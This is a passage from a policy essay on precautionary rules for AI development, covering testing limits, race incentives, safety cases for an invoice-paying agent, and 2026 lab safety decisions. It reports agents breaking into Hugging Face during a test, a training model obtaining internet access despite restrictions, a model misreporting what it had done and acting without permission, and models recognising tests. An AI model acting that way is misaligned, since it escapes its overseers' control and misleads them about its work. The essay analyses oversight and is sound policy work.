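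A rule could allow for this by letting developers build a system in a closed environment but requiring them to show that it was safe before anyone used it. This suits the invoice agent, which the manufacturer can test on a practice copy of its accounts. It is less reassuring for the strongest systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that took effect only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

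Testing the finished system may not show clearly whether it is safe either. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes nine tests in ten. If the risk stays the same from test to test, that system has a 73% chance of passing three in a row, and a system with a 20% risk has a 51% chance. Bostrom accepts that such tests can identify terrible systems but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

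The Future of Life Institute cites the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a precedent for pausing. Biologists had halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on rules for continuing safely. This is a good precedent for a temporary pause followed by supervised research, but not for waiting for proof of safety before any experiments, because much of what biologists learned came from the research that followed.

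### When careful developers stop and careless ones continue

A rule may also fail because only careful developers obey it. Suppose two companies are racing to launch a system. Going first is worth 10 to a company and going second is worth 2. The first launch, whoever makes it, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each company 100. A company that expects its rival to launch anyway faces an expected loss of 10 from disaster whatever it does. It can expect

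10 − 10 = 0

from going first, and

2 − 10 = −8

from holding back. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the results would be −90 and −98, so going first would still be better by 8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same effect in a fuller model. The shared cost of catastrophe drops out of each company's decision, so making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race.

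The paper's remedy is a penalty that only the company responsible for an unsafe launch would pay. In the example, a penalty above 80 would make holding back the better choice, because a 10% chance of paying 80 cancels the advantage of going first. The company would have to set the money aside before launching, since there might be nobody left to collect it after a catastrophe. But the penalty works only if a regulator can impose it on both companies.

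This is difficult when the companies are in different countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The institute wrote in its FAQs in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up, a claim that now looks doubtful. Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide agreement led by the United States and China, with inspections of the chips used for AI. They admit that this would mean giving up some beneficial AI and could help authoritarian governments, and that the political will does not yet exist.

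Bostrom warns that a pause might push development into secret programmes, military projects or less cooperative countries. Chips and methods could also keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden and dangerous once it ended. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they do not show that an unrestricted race would be safer.

Competition is less of an obstacle to controlling limited systems, because more of the harm falls on the people who choose to use them. If the manufacturer rejects an unsafe payment agent and a competitor buys it, the competitor's money is at risk. A careful seller of such agents could still lose customers to a careless one, but a national rule covering both could prevent this without a global treaty.

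### A rule applied to 100 systems

Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on the stakes. Suppose developers propose 100 systems, of which 5 are unsafe. A test passes 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones, and the rule lets developers build only those that pass.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 95 | 5 |
| Passed and built | 85.5 | 1 |
| Failed and blocked | 9.5 | 4 |

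Let *B* be the average benefit of a safe system and *H* the average harm from an unsafe one. Compared with building everything, the rule gives up 9.5 benefits and avoids 4 harms. It is therefore better only if

4*H* > 9.5*B*

or when the average harm is more than about 2.4 times the average benefit. A complete ban would avoid one more harm but give up another 85.5 benefits, so it is better than the test only when *H* exceeds 85.5 times *B*.

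| Average harm divided by average benefit | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 2.4 | Build everything |
| From about 2.4 to 85.5 | Build what passes the test |
| Above 85.5 | Build nothing until there is a better test |

Without a test, the choice is between building all 100 systems and building none. Building none is better when 5*H* is greater than 95*B*, that is, when the average harm is more than 19 times the average benefit. Above that ratio, blocking an untested system is the better default, so it makes sense for developers to carry the burden of proof.

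These limits depend heavily on the share of unsafe systems, which nobody knows in advance. If only one system in 100 were unsafe, the test would be better than building everything only if the average harm exceeded about 12 times the average benefit. If 20 in 100 were unsafe, the average harm would only have to exceed half the average benefit.

The example also assumes that a blocked system is never released. If developers could later prove that the 9.5 safe systems were safe, and the delay lost only a tenth of their benefits, the limit would fall from about 2.4 to 0.24. This is a strong argument for letting developers resubmit blocked systems. But they should have to fix something or provide new evidence first, because an unsafe system would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

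### Weak, reversible systems and catastrophic ones

Suppose each of the 100 systems is a payment agent. A safe one is worth £20,000 a year to its owner, and an unsafe one loses £5,000 before someone stops it, so the average harm is a quarter of the average benefit. Requiring the test would prevent £20,000 of losses but give up £190,000 of benefits, before counting the cost of testing. The owners would do better to use the agents and watch them closely.

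If the agents had unrestricted access to their owners' accounts, an unsafe one might lose £200,000. The test would then prevent £800,000 of losses for the same £190,000 of lost benefits, so it would be well worth requiring. Owners can often avoid the need for the test by restricting the agent's access and making it quicker to stop, which reduces *H* without requiring anyone to prove that the model is safe.

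The EU's principle of proportionality supports this distinction. It requires measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced, as Mougan, Morlock and Aguirre (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. A compulsory test would be hard to defend as balanced for the first group of payment agents, but much easier to defend for the second.

Averages are a poor guide when a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. With five unsafe systems and a test that catches each one 80% of the time, the chance of catching all five is

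0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

assuming the results are independent. There would therefore be a 67% chance that at least one got through. For a 99% chance of catching all five, the test would have to catch 99.8% of unsafe systems. That is a great deal to ask of a test that a model may recognise.

Even a perfect estimate of the danger would not settle what to do about a single system that could bring either enormous benefits or extinction. If *p* is the probability that it is unsafe, building it has a positive expected value when

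*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

In Bostrom's simplest model, success adds 1,360 years to the average life and failure takes away 40, so the highest acceptable chance of failure is 97%. If extinction counts as a thousand times worse because it also prevents future generations, that limit falls to about 3%. People who agree on how safe a system is could therefore disagree about whether to build it because they give different weight to future generations.

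Bostrom accepts that a rule allowing development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he thinks the standards would be hard to write precisely. Standards for a payment agent could specify the accounts it can use, the most it can spend and how quickly someone must be able to stop it. The 2025 statement leaves the standards for superintelligence to a future scientific consensus and does not specify what evidence should produce that consensus.

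## Showing that a system is safe enough to build

Enforcing a precautionary rule requires deciding who must show what, to whom, and at which stage, and what happens if they fail. The manufacturer can settle these questions for its invoice-paying agent in an afternoon, but AI companies and the US government spent much of 2026 disagreeing about how to answer them for the most capable models. The strictest rule would require a mathematical proof of safety, which some critics of advanced AI argue nobody can ever supply.

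### What no procedure can decide

The argument starts with the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. The problem is to determine whether a program will eventually finish on a given input or run forever. This is different from whether people can switch the program off, since cutting the power stops it in either case. Running the program and waiting does not answer the question, because a program that is still running after a year might finish the next day.

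Turing showed that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. Suppose somebody had written one, called Checker. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to determine whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If Checker answers "finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if Checker answers "runs forever", Contrary finishes. When the programmer gives Contrary its own text, Checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, so Checker cannot exist.

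In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to any fact about programs' results that is true of some programs and false of others. Rice's theorem implies, for example, that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it ever orders a payment above £500.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint published in a journal in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. They assume the best case, in which people have written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. They then ask whether any procedure could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. If a harmful action is added to the end of any harmless program, the combined program does the harm only if the original one finishes. A procedure that could always predict harm would therefore also solve the halting problem.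 They conclude that containment has no general computable solution either.

Yampolskiy, who reproduces the theorem, notes that it holds "only for arbitrary programs". It is therefore much less of an obstacle to a precautionary rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. No regulator could give a correct verdict on every program submitted. Under such a rule, though, a regulator can refuse permission for any program not shown to be safe enough, and developers can write programs that are easier to check.

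Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, somebody could work out which it will do. In practice, even 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For a language model with billions of weights, size is a more serious obstacle than Turing's result.

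Some small programs, however, can be checked in every possible case. Suppose the manufacturer puts a gate between its agent and the bank. The gate rejects any payment above £10,000 or to a supplier who is not on an approved list, holds anything else above £500 until a person releases it, and sends the rest. There are a million possible amounts up to £10,000 in whole pence. The supplier is either approved or not, and a person has either released the payment or not, which makes four million cases. A computer can check them all in seconds and confirm that no payment above £500 goes out without a person's release.

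This proof holds however badly the model behaves, but it covers only the gate. It assumes that the agent has no other route to the bank and cannot forge a release. It also doesn't rule out paying a forged £400 invoice from someone posing as an approved supplier, because the gate can't check whether an invoice is forged. Unlike Alfonseca and colleagues, a manufacturer cannot assume a precise definition of harm, and it needs a different kind of argument for everything outside the gate.

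### A safety case for the invoice agent

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

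That proposal leaves out companies that build products on somebody else's model. The manufacturer is further still from the training data, so its case can't depend on knowing how the developer trained the model. Here the manufacturer lets the agent send payments of up to £500 by itself. The bank sends no more than £2,000 from the agent's account on any working day, and nothing at weekends. The bookkeeper checks the account at the end of each working day.

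| Part of the case | What the manufacturer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | While the agent pays only this company's invoices, its unaided payments can lose at most £2,000 before someone notices |
| Evidence | The check of the gate's four million cases, a test payment that the bank refused, a list of everything the agent's credentials open, and 300 trials in which it stopped |
| Weakest assumption | Somebody checks the account every working day and can recognise a wrong payment |
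| Condition for withdrawal | A missed check, a new model, tool or credential, or any payment sent after an instruction to stop |

The claim is about money, and the most important evidence for it would be the same if the model were much worse. The weakest assumption is about the bookkeeper. If she takes two weeks' holiday and nobody replaces her, the agent could lose £2,000 on each of ten working days, £20,000 in total. Writing the assumption down makes it more likely that someone will arrange cover before she leaves. If a condition for withdrawal occurs, the case lapses and a person must release every payment until someone revises the case.

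A safety case for a leading model needs claims that are much harder to support. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is assessing at OpenAI. They are that training gave the models no incentive to work against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people have four months to examine these claims. A bank limit cannot support any of them. The second and third depend on not having found such behaviour, which is weak evidence unless the search was a good one.

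### What medicines, aircraft and reactors have that a model lacks

Supporters of a rule often point out that other industries already need approval before their products can be used. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares leading models to cars, aircraft and medicines, and wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse a release. The products of these industries have properties that make it possible to show they are safe enough, and general-purpose models mostly lack those properties.

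| Product | What a regulator can examine before approval | What a general-purpose model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Trials of a fixed dose, for a stated disease, against a comparison group | A stated use |
| Aircraft | Structures loaded beyond anything expected in service, and failure rates for separate parts | Parts that fail separately and at known rates |
| Nuclear plant | Chains of failures that could release radiation, with an estimated frequency for each | A reasonably complete list of the ways it could fail |

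Researchers can test a medicine on patients who have the disease it is meant to treat, and count the outcomes. But people use a general-purpose model for whatever they like, so no trial could include a fair sample of future requests. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a patient's body does not react differently to a drug because it is given in a trial.

Aviation is the most instructive comparison, because its standard is too strict for anyone to establish by testing alone. Regulators usually expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flying would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers argue from the parts instead. If each of two independent control systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour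 about once in

100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion hours

The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A developer who uses a second copy of a model to check the first cannot multiply the failure probabilities in this way, because the copies share their weights and probably many of their mistakes. The manufacturer can come closer to the aviation argument, because its gate and its bank's daily limit run on different computers under different companies, and neither is connected to the model's training.

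*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives nuclear power as an example of an industry whose operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. Karnofsky thinks AI could easily need decades to reach that maturity. OpenAI partly agrees. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" that is hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

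Approval is also slow. Amodei says a medicine usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models, so a developer that waited that long would release its model into a market full of stronger ones. An approval process for AI has to be much faster or apply to nearly every developer.

Karnofsky instead proposes that companies adopt rough commitments early, such as a promise to add a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular capability, and improve them as they learn. He suggests that critics should pay less attention to how rigorous the first version is, and more to how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions. This is sensible where nobody yet knows what a good test looks like, although a company can also revise a commitment to make it weaker.

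### How developers have applied the rule to themselves

By 2025 several leading companies had put versions of the rule in writing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it compares set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes, need safeguards during development too. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a commitment in Anthropic's policy to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

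Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense for a company in a race, but the commitment now applies mainly when pausing would do little harm to the company's competitive position.

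OpenAI became stricter after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run resumed on 28 August. On 20 September a model in training obtained limited internet access despite the new restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

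Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

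This is the best evidence so far that a developer will apply a safety standard to its own product even when it loses something by doing so. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same with a model that is dangerous to outsiders but popular with customers. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a poor product as well as an unsafe one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the same base, so it lost a release but not the underlying model.

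On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for building towards safety cases. They covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Their recommendations include tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress if exceeded, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, goes further. The company says it has introduced safety cases, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra at the time. The reviews are internal, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

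Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in general releases. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still opposes stopping development altogether and believes that people can build AI safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or why he would notice if he were wrong.

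In all of these cases the company chose the standard, judged its own evidence and decided when to continue. No US agency had clear authority to make these decisions instead. Perez quotes the executive order of June 2026 as stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. This wording does not prevent Congress from creating such a requirement. Developers who needed no approval to build a model could still lose it after release. A week after the order was signed, the government used export controls to have two released models withdrawn, under a standard that nobody had published.

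### What a workable rule needs

A rule needs a threshold so that developers know whether it applies to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes one that Anthropic proposed in June. It would cover developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross such a threshold. But the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, so Anthropic wants annual reviews and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability.

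OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It favours measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, then

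perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave each correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and has no pass mark to aim at, but it leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. They also don't account for a model's tools or passwords. It seems better to use the amount of computing to decide in advance who must make a safety case, and direct tests of capability to decide what the case must show.

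The standard of evidence has to be set before the results are known. OpenAI suggests that the criteria for passing the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. That is a reasonable focus, but a standard would also have to state how much misbehaviour monitors must catch, in which tests, and with what certainty. Comparing a model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is easier, but a model can pass that comparison and still be unsafe if its predecessor was unsafe or if its greater ability makes the same rate of misbehaviour more harmful.

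Someone other than the developer then has to judge the evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, which Mynavi News lists in detail in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would assess risks before training a new leading model, before using it internally and before releasing it. A government agency or a licensed third party would test and audit the models. After a failure, authorities could block training or use, a decision that voluntary policies leave to the company. thezvi supports independent audits of the risk assessments but suspects that a determined company could satisfy any specified assessment on paper.

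The first outside assessments show that the terms matter. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. As he describes them, the agreements also do not give the assessors power to stop a release.

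Companies also need to know that their rivals face the same rule. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could reduce this problem among its members, but three American companies cannot inspect a Chinese one. That kind of inspection would require governments to act, for example by monitoring AI computers, as Barnett and Scher propose.

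A conditional halt differs from a ban because it includes a way to restart. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt includes one, though they say that reaching the "justified confidence" it requires might take decades. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Its supporters may be right, but they have to defend a ban, since no evidence of safety would lift the prohibition.

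Amodei proposes a fixed delay instead. After a large gain in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the authorities could extend the wait. If each model helped build its successor, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is now testing on itself would allow 26. The delay gives researchers time to examine a model, but it is useful only if they can extend it when they find a problem.

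### How much of this a weak system should face

Little of this procedure suits the invoice agent. An outside assessment might cost £20,000, which would use up a year's benefit from a typical payment agent, and the bank already limits the possible loss to £2,000. A one-page safety case and a day of trials would cost a few hundred pounds. Anthropic's proposed threshold would exempt small models anyway, since training one with eight billion weights takes about a fourteenth of 10²⁵ calculations.

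Exempting small models from every requirement would still be a mistake, because the harm they can do depends on how they are used. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers who are behind the leaders, suggests keeping the burden low by starting with cheap preliminary tests and adding stricter measures only if a model crosses a capability threshold. Requirements could similarly depend on how a model is used. An agent that monitors patients would need a more detailed safety case than one that pays small invoices, even if both ran on the same model.

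| Condition | Invoice agent | Weak system that could injure people | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A change of model, tool or access reopens the case | The use itself | Computing used in training, then tested capability |
| Evidence | One-page safety case and stop trials | The same, with supervised trials where people will use it | Safety case before training, internal use and release |
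| Judge | A colleague who does not need the agent running | An outside specialist | A public agency, or an evaluator it licenses, with power to block |
| Check on rivals | None | One national rule for all sellers | Inspection across companies and countries |
| Restart | Fault fixed, then a trial on practice accounts | The same, with the specialist's agreement | Stated evidence, and a deadline for the judge's answer |

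A developer who publishes a weak model's weights needs a different safety case. It cannot include a condition for withdrawal or rely on a gate, a payment limit or a bookkeeper, since each new owner decides whether to have them. It has to be based on what the model could do if strangers removed its safeguards and gave it better tools. For a model that can do little more than sort invoices, a few cheap tests may be enough to show that it could do little harm. The same tests will be less conclusive as small models improve. The developer has to finish testing before anyone downloads the model.
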